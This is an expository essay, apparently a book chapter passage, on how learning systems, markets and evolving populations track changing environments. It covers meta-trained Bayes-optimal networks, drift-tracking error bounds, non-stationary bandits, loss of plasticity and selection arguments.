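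This result describes the best possible network. Genewein and colleagues add that a real network will match it only if some setting of its parameters represents the Bayesian solution and training finds that setting. The strong form thus has its own convergence problem, and only experiments can show whether training overcomes it.

### Comparisons with exact solutions

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks on each of 14 simple tasks for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal solution. In ten of the tasks, the networks predicted random draws, such as flips of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, they chose repeatedly between two levers with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps. Over 500 test episodes, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the optimal solution.

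They also compared what the networks and the optimal agents stored in memory. A Bayesian predictor of coin flips only needs to count heads and tails, so it treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads alike. The trained networks sometimes stored the two histories differently, which is redundant but doesn't necessarily affect their predictions. Networks with access to only the last few observations did much worse.

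These results support the convergence claim, but only for very small problems. The lever tasks took 100 million training steps. The environment also stayed fixed within each episode, so the networks had to identify an unknown environment but did not have to detect changes in it.

Genewein and colleagues added such changes. Their networks read strings of 256 zeros and ones and predicted each next symbol. The probability of a one stayed constant within each segment of a string, then changed to a new random value at a hidden switching point. In one version, the source switched halfway through the string with probability 1/2. If it did, each half switched at its own midpoint with probability 1/2, and so on, for an average of four switches per string. In another version, a segment became less likely to end the longer it had lasted.

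Both versions have an efficient exact predictor, an algorithm that weights the possible switching patterns correctly. Genewein and colleagues compared these predictors with five kinds of network, including transformers, the type behind most language models. They trained each kind from ten random starting points and tested it on 10,000 strings. They measured regret against an oracle that is given every switching point and probability. The exact predictors have positive regret because they need a few symbols to detect a switch, so a network is near-optimal if its regret is close to theirs.

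Nearly all the networks met this standard. In the version where long segments tend to last, every network from every starting point matched the exact predictor almost perfectly. In the version with switches at midpoints, the best network of each kind came close, except for the simplest kind, which did slightly worse. When the switches came at regular intervals, the networks learned the schedule and did as well as a predictor given the switch times in advance.

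The experiment shows that a frozen network can be near-optimal in an environment that keeps changing. Genewein and colleagues caution that they tested only binary symbols and four kinds of switching. They are optimistic about more complex data, but for most real data nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal predictions needed to check whether a network is near-optimal.

Language models also learn in context, although nobody explicitly sets up this training loop for them. Genewein and colleagues suggest that text provides something similar, because documents often change topic without warning and a model predicts the next word better if it infers the current topic. They also describe earlier work in which agents trained on 25 billion distinct tasks in simulated 3D worlds could adapt to new tasks within seconds or minutes. In another experiment they describe, networks trained on up to 16.8 million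 variants of an image-labelling task. The networks learned new tasks in context only when they were large enough and their training tasks varied enough.

### Stationarity one level up

Memory-based meta-learning still requires stationarity, but in the distribution of environments rather than in each environment. In the experiment with switching sources, the probability of a one changed several times per string, but the process that generated the switches stayed the same throughout training and in the main tests. Gazi and colleagues describe the general case, in which data look non-stationary because they depend on a hidden state, but the process that generates them is fixed.

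The strong form therefore relies on the training mixture resembling the changes that occur in deployment, much as the weak form relies on training examples resembling deployment examples. There is also less data on changes than on individual examples. A year of records might contain a billion payments but only a dozen new kinds of fraud from which to learn how fraud changes.

The networks that Genewein and colleagues trained were no longer guaranteed to be optimal when tested on a different distribution of switches. Those trained on long-lasting segments made almost the same errors as the exact predictor for that kind of data. Those trained on switches at midpoints were slightly more robust than their exact counterpart, but the better a network had fitted its training distribution, the less robust it seemed to be. On a longer string without switches, one network trained on strings of 256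 symbols did worst around positions where its training had led it to expect a switch.

Adapting can even be worse than not adapting. Suppose the predictor trained on coins that land heads either 80% or 20% of the time is given a fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds it assigns to having the 80% coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. Chance imbalances between heads and tails will keep it confident in one of two wrong answers most of the time, which adds about 0.3 bits per flip to its prediction loss. A predictor that ignored its observations and always gave heads a 50% chance would be exactly right. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes the general problem that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in new situations as if it knew how uncertain they were. The paper proposes ways of training agents to act differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge, and reports that this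 works in simple decision experiments.

Training on changing environments may also produce an agent that doesn't adapt at all, if the changes come too often. In *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023) evolved simple agents that had to predict the value of food from its ingredients while the values of the ingredients switched back and forth. As switches became more frequent, the evolved learning rate first rose, then fell, and eventually reached zero. When switches came very quickly, the agents did best by sticking to the average of the two environments. This is near-optimal for the conditions in which they evolved, but such an agent couldn't learn the current values if the switches later became less frequent.

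Defenders of the strong form can reply that the higher level is often stable. Fraudsters' methods may change every month while the ways they look for weaknesses stay much the same. A developer can also make the training mixture very broad without adding much to the system's total log loss. Genewein and colleagues show that if the mixture gives weight $w$ to the environment that the system actually meets, the Bayesian predictor's total log loss exceeds that of a predictor made for that environment by at most $\log(1/w)$. If $w$ is one in a thousand, the bound is about 10 bits in total, however many predictions the system makes. Making the mixture twice as broad, so that each environment gets half the weight, adds one bit.

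This is the best argument for the strong form, and it explains why varied training can work well even if the developer doesn't know what will change. But the extra loss stays fixed only if a single environment in the mixture describes everything that happens. When the environment keeps switching, each pattern of switches counts as a separate environment. A string of 256 symbols has about 172 million patterns with exactly four switches. If they all have equal weight, not knowing which one is correct can increase the loss by up to 27 bits, and this increase grows with the number of switches.

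The bound also covers only prediction, where a system is penalized for a mistake but carries on and learns from it. An agent that acts may discover what kind of environment it is in only by doing something it can't undo. There is also no bound if $w$ is zero, as it was for the fair coin. However broad the training is, it can't cover every possible environment, so a developer has to hope that new technologies, laws or kinds of attack resemble something in the mixture.

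The stability of the higher level is most doubtful when people can study how a system adapts. A fraudster who notices that a detector becomes less strict after a run of honest payments can make some honest payments before a fraudulent one. This exploits the adaptation that training produced, and a detector that adapts faster may be easier to exploit. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues think that the mechanisms that let a language model learn from its context plausibly also make it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

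## How closely a learner can follow a moving optimum

A system that has learned to adapt must still see evidence of a change before it can respond, and the environment may have changed again by then. It therefore loses some performance even if it uses its data as well as possible. The loss depends mostly on how much the environment changes between observations and whether the changes follow a pattern.

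### Noise and delay

Suppose a learner tracks a single number, such as the demand for a product. At every step the number moves up or down by a random amount with mean zero and variance $q$, so it follows a random walk. The learner sees the number with an independent random error of variance $r$, and moves its estimate $x$ part of the way towards the observation $y$:

$$x \leftarrow x + a(y - x)$$

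The step size $a$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the learner forgets, because each later step multiplies an observation's influence by $1-a$. If the newest observation has a weight of one, the total weight approaches $1/a$, as Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025) note in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*. A step size of 0.01 therefore gives the learner a memory of roughly 100 observations, while 0.5 gives it a memory of about two.

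Let $P$ be the mean squared error of the estimate when the next observation arrives. Over one step, the learner keeps a share $1-a$ of its old error and takes in a share $a$ of the observation's error, and then the target moves. These contributions are independent, so their variances add. In the long run the error is the same from one step to the next:

$$P = (1-a)^2 P + a^2 r + q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{q + a^2 r}{a(2-a)}.$$

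For $r = 1$ and $q = 0.01$, the formula gives these errors:

| Step size $a$ | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.51 |
| 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.013 | 0.35 |

The learner averages out almost all the noise with the smallest step size but relies on observations that are long out of date, while with the largest it keeps up with the target but also responds to random errors. Designers of adaptive filters in signal processing face the same trade-off, and *A Novel Family of Adaptive Filtering Algorithms Based on The Logarithmic Cost* (2013) gives a formula of the same form for one such filter. Biological populations can also lag behind a changing optimum.

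The best step size here is about 0.095. When drift is slow, the error at the best step size is close to $\sqrt{qr}$, so the variance of the drift has to fall a hundredfold for the error to fall tenfold. The error can shrink to zero only if $q$ is zero. In that case, the learner can keep reducing its step size, as the convergence proof for Q-learning requires.

No method can do better than 0.105 in this example if the noise and the movements are Gaussian. The Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating a hidden, moving quantity, amounts here to the update above with the best step size. *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) explains that it is the best linear filter and, with Gaussian noise, the best of any kind. A learner that uses it has no regret against the best policy with the same information. But its estimate is typically off by about 0.3, so it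 has regret at every step against a dynamic oracle that always knows the number, for as long as the drift continues.

### Drift with and without a pattern

The floor of 0.105 depends on the target moving unpredictably. If the target instead rises by exactly 0.1 at every step, its average squared movement is still 0.01, but the simple tracker trails it by $0.1/a$ on average. With a step size of 0.095, this lag is about 1.05, which adds 1.1 to the squared error. Retuning the step size to about 0.31 brings the total squared error down to 0.29. But a learner that fits a straight line to the data can estimate the trend and extrapolate, so its error goes to zero as observations accumulate.

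Rare jumps are also easier to follow than a random walk. If the target stays still except for a jump of 10 in either direction about once every 10,000 steps, the average squared movement is again 0.01, and the simple tracker's best error is again 0.105. A learner that averages everything since the last jump, and restarts when an observation lands far from its estimate, has an error of only about 0.011. Nearly all of that error comes from the single step at each jump before the learner can detect it.

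So an agent's performance depends on whether it assumes the right kind of change. The straight-line learner would do badly if the trend reversed, and the jump detector would be slow to respond to a gradual drift.

When the learner can't count on any pattern in the target's movement, theorists try to bound its worst-case error. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) lets the target move in any way, as long as its average squared movement per step is at most $w$. If the learner starts at the target's true position and observes the target with noise of variance 1, a suitable constant step size keeps its average squared error below $2w^{1/3}$. For $w = 0.01$, this bound is about 0.43.

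Khodadadian also proves that, for Gaussian noise and a moderate amount of movement, no method can guarantee an average error below $w^{1/3}/4096$. This holds even for a method that sees all the observations, including future ones, before making any estimate. Part of the error therefore comes from noise that hindsight cannot remove, not from delay. For $w = 0.01$, this lower limit is only about 0.00005. As the target moves faster, the upper and lower limits grow at the same rate, but they are a factor of about 8,000 apart, so they show how the error scales much better than how large it is.

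Correlated errors make tracking harder because averaging removes them more slowly. Khodadadian shows that the worst-case error grows by a factor of $\tau^{2/3}$, where $\tau$ measures how long the errors persist. If each error has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, $\tau$ is 9 and the factor is about 4.

Learners that follow a changing loss function face the same trade-off. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, study stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts parameters in the direction that seems to reduce the loss. Their bound on the squared distance from the optimum includes a noise term that grows with the step size and a drift term that shrinks as the step size grows, so no step size can remove both. When drift is slow relative to noise, they recommend starting with large steps and reducing them to a critical size,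 but not to zero. They assume that the loss has a single valley with steep enough sides. The loss functions of large neural networks don't have this shape, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly.

Choosing the best step size requires knowing how fast the target moves. Khodadadian proposes running several trackers with different step sizes and combining their estimates. The combination does almost as well as the best tracker, with a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of the number of trackers. But the method requires extra unbiased observations of the target to score the trackers, and these may be as hard to obtain as the original data.

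Fast change also favours simpler models. Hübler and Pines (1994), in *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment*, simulated agents that predicted a chaotic system whose governing parameter drifted. Agents did best with a longer memory when the data were noisier and a shorter memory when the system changed faster. In fast-changing systems, they also did best with few model parameters, since they had too little recent data to estimate many.

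### Choosing among changing rewards

In many settings, a learner observes only the results of the actions it takes. In the earlier example, action A's chance of success falls while B's stays the same, and an agent that always chose B would never detect it if A recovered. To detect such changes, a learner has to keep trying actions that look worse, and each trial may reduce its reward.

In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi work out how much this must cost. An agent chooses among $K$ actions $T$ times. The average rewards can change in any way, as long as their total movement stays within a budget $V$. For every policy that relies only on past observations, some sequence of changes leads to a dynamic regret of at least

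$$C\,(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

where $C$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on $K$, $V$ or $T$.

The proof divides the $T$ decisions into batches. In each batch, one action succeeds with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$ and the others with probability $1/2$. The best action is drawn at random for each batch, so nothing the agent learned in earlier batches helps it. If a batch has $B$ decisions and $\varepsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt{B}$, the agent can't reliably identify the best action before the batch ends. Its regret is therefore about $\sqrt{B}$ per batch, or $T/\sqrt{B}$ in total. Shorter batches increase total regret but use more of the budget $V$. When there are few actions, the shortest batches the budget allows have about $(T/V)^{2/3}$ decisions, which gives a total regret of about $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

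Dividing by $T$ gives a regret per decision of about $(V/T)^{1/3}$. If the environment drifts at a constant rate, $V$ grows in proportion to $T$, so the regret per decision never shrinks. If the total change $V$ is fixed, the regret per decision goes to zero, but cutting it to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many decisions, compared with a hundred times as many in a stationary environment.

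How closely a learner can follow a moving optimum depends on how much the environment changes per decision, not per month. If two companies face the same monthly drift, but one makes a thousand decisions a month and the other a million, the second company's worst-case regret per decision is about a tenth of the first's. An AI product with millions of users may therefore follow changes in their tastes closely, but a system that advises on a few large investments a year can't follow changes in the market nearly as well.

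Besbes, Gur and Zeevi also give a policy that comes close to this limit by restarting a standard algorithm at fixed intervals and discarding everything it has learned. In their simulations with a fixed budget, its regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.67}$. When the budget grew almost in proportion to $T$, regret grew in proportion to $T$. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that an agent can achieve regret of the same order if, instead of restarting, it uses a sliding window of recent observations or gradually discounts old ones.

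The lower bound assumes that the changes are as unhelpful as the budget allows, and agents can do much better when change has more structure. If the best action switches only a fixed number of times and the agent knows this, its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, the same as in a stationary environment. *Rotting bandits* are problems in which an action's value can fall only when the agent takes it, as when a joke wears out with repetition. *Rotting Bandits Are No Harder Than Stochastic Ones* describes an earlier result that, without noise, an agent is optimal up to a small constant factor if it always takes the action that gave the highest reward when last taken.

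Random drift falls between these cases. In *Adapting to a Changing Environment*, Slivkins and Upfal let the average reward of each of $k$ actions follow its own random walk between 0 and 1, with a typical movement of $\sigma$ per step. Their algorithm has regret per step of about $k\sigma$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If it also learns the true current average reward of the action it just took, regret per step falls to about $k\sigma^2$. With two actions and $\sigma = 0.01$, these are 0.02 and 0.0002, while the worst-case formula for a similar amount of arbitrary movement gives about 0.27. All three figures leave out constants, so only the large differences between them are meaningful.

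Even with the extra information, regret can't fall below the order of $k\sigma^2$. The two best actions are within $\sigma/4$ of each other with a probability of order $k\sigma$. When they are this close, either may move ahead by a similar amount in the next round, and the agent can't know which, so its expected loss is of order $\sigma$. Multiplying this loss by the probability that the actions are this close gives $k\sigma^2$.

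### The cost of updating a plan

In longer tasks, actions also affect which situations come next. The known guarantees have a similar form, but the number of situations enters too. Khodadadian's results carry over to estimating how much reward a given policy will collect in each state, though only with access to a simulator and some restrictions on how the environment changes. For an agent that also has to find a good policy, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, cite an algorithm with a total regret of at most about

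$$S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}H\,T^{2/3}$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions, a planning horizon of $H$ steps and a total change of $\Delta$ over $T$ rounds. A thousand times as many states makes this bound ten times as large. For an agent that faces an astronomical number of states, such as one that operates a computer, it guarantees nothing useful unless the agent can treat many states alike.

These bounds concern missing information. Papadimitriou and Peng study computation instead, assuming the agent is told exactly what has changed. The agent has already solved a decision problem when one action in one state becomes slightly more likely to lead to one next state and less likely to lead to another. They prove that keeping even a rough estimate of the best achievable value up to date can take time almost proportional to $SAH$ per change, averaged over a long sequence of changes. This is close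 to the size of the whole problem, so updating the estimate may be no faster than starting again.

The proof relies on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that no algorithm for a standard logic problem is much faster than trying every possible answer. If the conjecture holds, finding out whether any set in one collection of $n$ sets contains any set in a second collection of $n$ sets takes about $n^2$ steps. Papadimitriou and Peng turn the first collection into a decision problem in which the agent chooses a set and moves to a random member of it. They then change the environment for each set in the second collection in turn, so that only members of the current set lead to a reward. The best achievable value is high only if some set in the first collection contains the current set.

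Each new set requires only a few changes to the environment, so a fast way to update the value after every change would solve the set problem faster than the conjecture allows. Even a crude approximation of the value would be enough, because the value is either at least $H/4$ or at most $H/100$.

Changes that only give the agent new actions take much less computation to handle. The computation per change depends on the horizon and the required accuracy, but not on the number of states. A new action can never make the best plan worse, so value estimates only rise, and the algorithm can ignore increases too small to matter. This advantage disappears if the plan must be almost exactly optimal.

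The hardness result is about the worst case, and Papadimitriou and Peng say that such results are never conclusive in deep learning. A robot whose gripper weakens slightly, for example, probably doesn't need to replan everything. The result also doesn't cover neural networks that generalise across states, although Papadimitriou and Peng conjecture that something similar holds for them. Still, it undermines the assumption that an agent that was already optimal needs only a little work to adapt to a small change in the world. It is also a reason developers might retrain a system from scratch instead of adjusting it.

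### Networks that lose the ability to learn

So far we have assumed that the learner's ability to learn stays constant. In neural networks that keep training, the ability to learn new things may gradually decline, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier but can still learn something new.

In the best-known demonstration, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks, such as telling apart one pair of image categories after another. With standard methods, the networks learned later tasks less and less well, until they did no better than shallow networks. Continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values prevented this by giving the network fresh units to learn with.

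The networks in these experiments were far smaller than today's language models, so the results don't show how quickly a frontier model would lose plasticity. A developer can also avoid the problem by training a new network from scratch for each version, though this takes much more computation. A frozen system can't lose plasticity this way, because its weights don't change. The risk is greatest for systems that developers update continuously for years, which could otherwise follow a changing world most closely.

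### When the best agent never settles

Most of the results above treat learning as a way to reach a good policy, and change as the reason the agent can't stop learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) defines a continual reinforcement learning problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. It treats an agent as searching through a set of possible behaviours, and says that the agent stops learning if it eventually settles on one for good.

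An agent with limited capacity can face a moving optimum even in a stationary environment. Suppose an agent repeatedly travels 1,000 miles through one region and then 1,000 miles through another. Rain falls on 80% of the miles in the first region and 20% in the second. The agent must predict the chance of rain on each mile, but it can store only one number.

The best constant prediction is 50%, which is always off by 30 percentage points, a squared error of 0.09. If the agent moves its prediction 5% of the way towards each new observation, its average squared error is about 0.008, even though it is badly wrong for a while after crossing each border. The agent does best if it keeps updating its prediction, even though the climate never changes. A larger agent that could recognise the regions and store a prediction for each would converge on 80% and 20% and then have nothing left to learn.

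Whether the small agent "never converges" also depends on what counts as its behaviour. Its prediction keeps moving, but the rule "move 5% towards the latest observation" stays the same. A developer could freeze that rule, much like freezing a language model that adapts in context. The example therefore shows that a good agent may need to keep changing its memory, but not that its parameters must change. They would have to change only if no fixed rule within the agent's capacity could adapt well enough.

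The *big world hypothesis* is the idea that the world is always bigger than the agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to Javed and Sutton. An agent in such a world may lack the capacity to learn the optimal solution, and should keep updating an approximate one. Researchers usually model this by limiting the agent's memory or computing power, as in the example of the road. Lewandowski and colleagues object that these limits are often arbitrary and that they rule out the obvious remedy of building a larger agent.

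They instead place the agent inside its environment. In their model, the environment is a computation that can run any program, and the agent is a program running in a finite part of it. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple local rules, is one such environment. The environment is always larger than the agent.

The agent's goal in this model is *interactivity*, which is high when its future behaviour is complex but still predictable from its past experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and conclude that any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. In their experiments, standard deep nonlinear networks sustained interactivity poorly. Deep linear networks, which can represent only much simpler functions, sustained more interactivity as their size increased. This suggests that extra capacity helps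 only if the network can keep learning with it.

The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of goal. In the experiments, interactivity is how much an agent reduces its prediction error by continuing to learn, compared with a copy that stops. An agent that stops learning scores zero by definition. Someone who wants an agent to play checkers or drive a simulated car has no reason to value interactivity, and a fixed policy may serve them well.

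For ordinary goals, it matters how much performance an agent loses by settling on the best fixed policy it can store. In the road example, the loss disappears once the agent can store two numbers, and larger models may also need less adjustment in many tasks. But extra capacity doesn't help with facts that didn't exist when training ended, such as next year's prices. An agent can learn these only by continuing to observe the world.

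## The argument from selection

Even if each agent falls behind a changing environment, a population of agents might keep up with it, because competition removes the worst performers. The selection argument, which concludes that the survivors are near-optimal, has five premises:

1. Agents differ in how well they perform.
2. The differences persist, because agents keep their behaviour or pass it on to successors.
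3. Agents that perform better spread at the expense of the rest.
4. This goes on long enough to eliminate the worse agents.
5. What counts as performing better stays the same throughout.

*The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, gives conditions like premises 1 to 3 for natural selection and explains how each can fail. A population may lack variation, offspring may not reliably resemble their parents, and an unstable environment may leave organisms with traits that suited past conditions. Premises 4 and 5 together make up the equilibrium assumption that adaptation has had time to reach a stable point under conditions that still hold.

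Even if all five premises are true, they show only that the best of the agents present will win. The winner can be near-optimal only if a near-optimal agent was already among them or new variants keep appearing until one is near-optimal.

### Firms that survive

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profits, although few managers have enough information to do so. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that much economic analysis works without this assumption, because profitable firms survive and the rest disappear, whatever reasoning led to their results. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon everyone still driving is on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol stations are moved to another road, some of the stranded travellers can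 set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

Alchian also warns against treating long survival as evidence of skill. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss no longer leads. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. We can therefore infer little about a firm's management from its age unless we know how many firms started and what risks they took.

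He wrote that surviving firms only have to beat their actual competitors, as in a race that somebody wins "even if all the competitors loaf". This is a weaker conclusion than some later summaries suggest. The economics website Econlib, for example, reports him as arguing that the managers of surviving firms "came close to maximizing profits". He also denied that trial and error leads a firm to the optimum in a changing environment. To improve this way, a firm has to compare the results of different actions, and if conditions change between trials, the comparison doesn't show which action was better.

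Friedman (1953) went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, saying that natural selection helps to validate the hypothesis that firms maximise profits (quoted in *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley, 2007). He thought economists should judge the hypothesis by its predictions, and compared asking businessmen how they make decisions to asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. But his own example of cigarette makers shows that an approximation can fail when conditions change. He would treat them as perfect competitors to predict the effect of a new tax. Under the price controls of the Second World War, the same assumption implied that they would produce fewer cigarettes, but they produced many more.

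In 1951 the economist Stephen Enke argued that where firms compete actively, only those that optimise completely or almost completely will earn enough to stay in business in the long run. If so, the survivors would be close to the optimum and not just ahead of their rivals. This is plausible for a settled industry that new firms can easily enter, but much less plausible if conditions change before competition has eliminated the firms further from the optimum.

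The same reasoning applies to AI. Developers train several versions of a model and release the one that scores best, customers abandon products that disappoint them, and rivals copy what sells. Premise 2 holds better for AI than in biology, since a frozen system can be copied exactly. Premise 1 is less secure, because developers who copy each other's methods may produce models that share weaknesses. Premise 5 is doubtful even at a single moment, since developers select on test scores before release, while customers also care about price and convenience.

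### When markets select the best

Blume and Easley's survey describes a 1982 model in which Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter made the selection argument precise. Firms reinvest their earnings, so the most profitable ones grow fastest and eventually dominate. The result depends on fixed prices and on all firms having access to the same technology, which ensure that the same kind of firm is always the fittest. Nelson and Winter warned that the ranking of decision rules by profitability may change with market conditions.

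When prices respond to firms' decisions, the growth of one kind of firm changes how profitable the others are. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that the market may then never settle down, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

Profit and survival can also conflict. The survey reports a result by Dutta and Radner that when earnings are random, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends will keep only a limited reserve, which a run of losses will eventually exhaust. The firms most likely to survive are more cautious, so even a market that selects reliably doesn't select for the highest expected profit.

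Financial markets are a more favourable case, because traders with wrong beliefs lose money to traders with better ones. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible future event, a trader's survival depends only on patience and beliefs. Among equally patient traders, the market favours those who update by Bayes' rule from a prior that includes the truth. Within that group, it favours those whose priors have fewer unknown parameters, because they have less to learn.

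This result supports the selection argument, but the condition on the prior is hard to meet in a changing world. The truth includes all future changes, so a trader must have allowed for them in advance, just as a developer must include them in the training mixture. Until a change happens, a trader who never considered it may even outperform one who did.

The result can also fail when markets are incomplete. For example, if overoptimistic traders push up the price of an asset, traders with correct beliefs may sensibly decide to save less and spend more now, so their share of total wealth shrinks. Bhui and colleagues add that a mispricing can get worse before it corrects itself, which may bankrupt the traders who were right. The market for AI products is far from complete. Customers can't easily bet on which model will handle next year's tasks best, and a developer that prepares for those tasks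 may earn nothing from that work this year.

### The time a better variant needs

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (draft, November 2026), Lo and Zhao calculate how quickly selection responds to a change. In their model, every individual chooses action $a$ or $b$. In each generation, either $a$ succeeds for everyone, with probability $p$, or $b$ does. Individuals who chose the successful action have $m$ offspring, and the others have none.

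Members of a lineage inherit a probability $f$ of choosing $a$. A large lineage therefore grows by a factor of $mf$ when $a$ succeeds and $m(1-f)$ when $b$ succeeds, so its average log growth is

$$\log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f).$$

This is highest when $f = p$. A lineage that always chose the likelier action would die out the first time the other one succeeded. The growth that a lineage loses by using any other $f$ is

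$$p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f},$$

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the environment and the behaviour. The same quantity measured how much worse a meta-trained network predicts than the Bayesian ideal. Here it compares the probability of each outcome with the share of the lineage that bet on it, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and averages over what actually happens. Doubling a small mismatch between the two roughly quadruples it.

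The behaviour that wins in this model doesn't maximise expected payoff. If $b$ succeeds 70% of the time, an individual that always chooses $b$ has $0.7m$ offspring on average, while members of the fastest-growing lineage average $0.3m \times 0.3 + 0.7m \times 0.7 = 0.58m$. Measured by expected offspring, the winning behaviour has a normalised regret of 17%.

Now suppose that $p$ has long been 0.7 and drops to 0.3. Nearly everyone still has $f = 0.7$, which now loses

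$$0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.7} + 0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.34$$

in log growth per generation. The old lineage's typical growth factor is about 71% of the best possible one. One individual in 10,000 happens to have $f = 0.3$, which is now optimal. The ratio of this variant to the old type typically rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation, but it has to rise about 10,000-fold before the two are equally common. That takes $\log(10{,}000)/0.34$, or about 27 generations. The variant's share is still only 0.3% after 10 generations and 8% after 20. Each further tenfold reduction in its starting share adds about seven generations. If nobody has the better behaviour, selection can't spread it, and Lo and Zhao's model has no mutation to create it.

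If the environment reverses every 20 generations, the variant typically grows to 8% of the population and then shrinks at the same rate. Most of the population keeps the old behaviour throughout, even during the half of the time when a much better alternative exists. Luck also affects the variant's share because everyone shares the same outcomes. In about 24% of populations, a favourable run would take the variant past half by generation 20.

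Selection would eventually favour a compromise over both specialists, because it has the best average of the fixed behaviours. A lineage with $f = 0.5$ loses about 0.08 per generation under either condition, while each specialist loses 0.34 half of the time and nothing the other half, an average of 0.17. Starting from one in 10,000, the compromise would typically overtake the old behaviour after roughly 100 generations. It is never the best behaviour for the current condition, and an agent that could tell which condition it was in would do better.

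The example also shows that a behaviour can beat its rivals without being near-optimal. Suppose that $p$ stays at 0.3 permanently, but the population contains only the behaviours $f = 0.7$ and $f = 0.5$. The second takes over completely and keeps losing 0.08 per generation. All five premises hold, but the survivors never reach the optimum. Selection supports the claim that survivors are better than the rivals they have faced, by the standard that decided who survived. Whether they are near-optimal depends on which variants were available.

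### Simplicity under rapid change

Frequent change can also affect how complex the survivors are. In *Fitness and Overfitness*, Rappeport and Nitzan (2025) simulated organisms as functions that turn environmental cues, such as temperature, into traits. Functions with more adjustable parameters counted as more complex. The simulation started with the same number of randomly generated functions at each level of complexity, and those with better traits multiplied.

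When the best response to the cues stayed fixed, selection eventually favoured functions about as complex as the environment required. Simpler functions did better at first because their average quality was higher. The complex functions varied more, and the best of them were excellent but needed time to spread. When the environment changed every 50 generations, this early phase kept restarting and the simple functions kept their advantage. They could win even when the complex group contained the best function for every environment, because the environment changed before that function became common.

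The cause in Rappeport and Nitzan's simulations is that selection has too little time, not that recent data is scarce, as in Hübler and Pines's. Rappeport and Nitzan's organisms don't fit anything to data. They also don't mutate, and they can't sense which environment they are in. Rappeport and Nitzan expect that organisms able to sense this might have an advantage. The result therefore applies better to systems with fixed responses than to a language model that can recognise a new situation from its context.

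### Adding learning and search

Lo and Zhao compare selection alone with two faster processes. In the first, which they call Lamarckian, individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they have learned. Each generation closes a fixed share $\lambda$ of the gap between its behaviour and the new optimum. In the second, agent-directed evolution, individuals first generate several variants of their own behaviour, and each variant closes a random part of the gap. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, and learning then improves it further.

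In the simulations, $p$ moves from 0.4 to 0.6, one individual in 10,000 already has the new optimal behaviour, and $\lambda$ is 10%. Each variant can close up to half of the gap. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to reduce the population's growth loss to 1% of its initial value. Inherited learning takes 22 generations, and agent-directed search takes 6.2 with one variant per generation or 3.9 with ten. More variants always help, but the benefit approaches a ceiling unless a single variant can close almost the whole gap.

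Adding search to learning always speeds up adaptation in this model. Inherited learning has a higher long-run rate than selection alone only if $\lambda > 1 - e^{-\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the old behaviour's initial loss per generation. Learning must close at least 8% of the gap per generation in the simulations, and at least 29% in the example where $p$ falls from 0.7 to 0.3. After a larger change, the old lineage falls behind faster, so learning must also be faster to outperform selection alone.

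The model's assumptions favour learning and search, because the environment changes only once and every lesson and every variant moves behaviour towards the new optimum. In practice, finding out which way the optimum has moved is often the hardest part.

### Searching for the wrong thing

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that scores behaviour against the wrong target. Learning and search then move the agents' behaviour towards that target, and generating more variants speeds this up. The agents' scores keep improving, but their true loss settles at the divergence between the environment and the target. In the earlier example, if the environment has moved to 0.3 but the evaluator rewards behaviour close to 0.5, the agents end up losing 0.08 per generation despite an almost perfect score.

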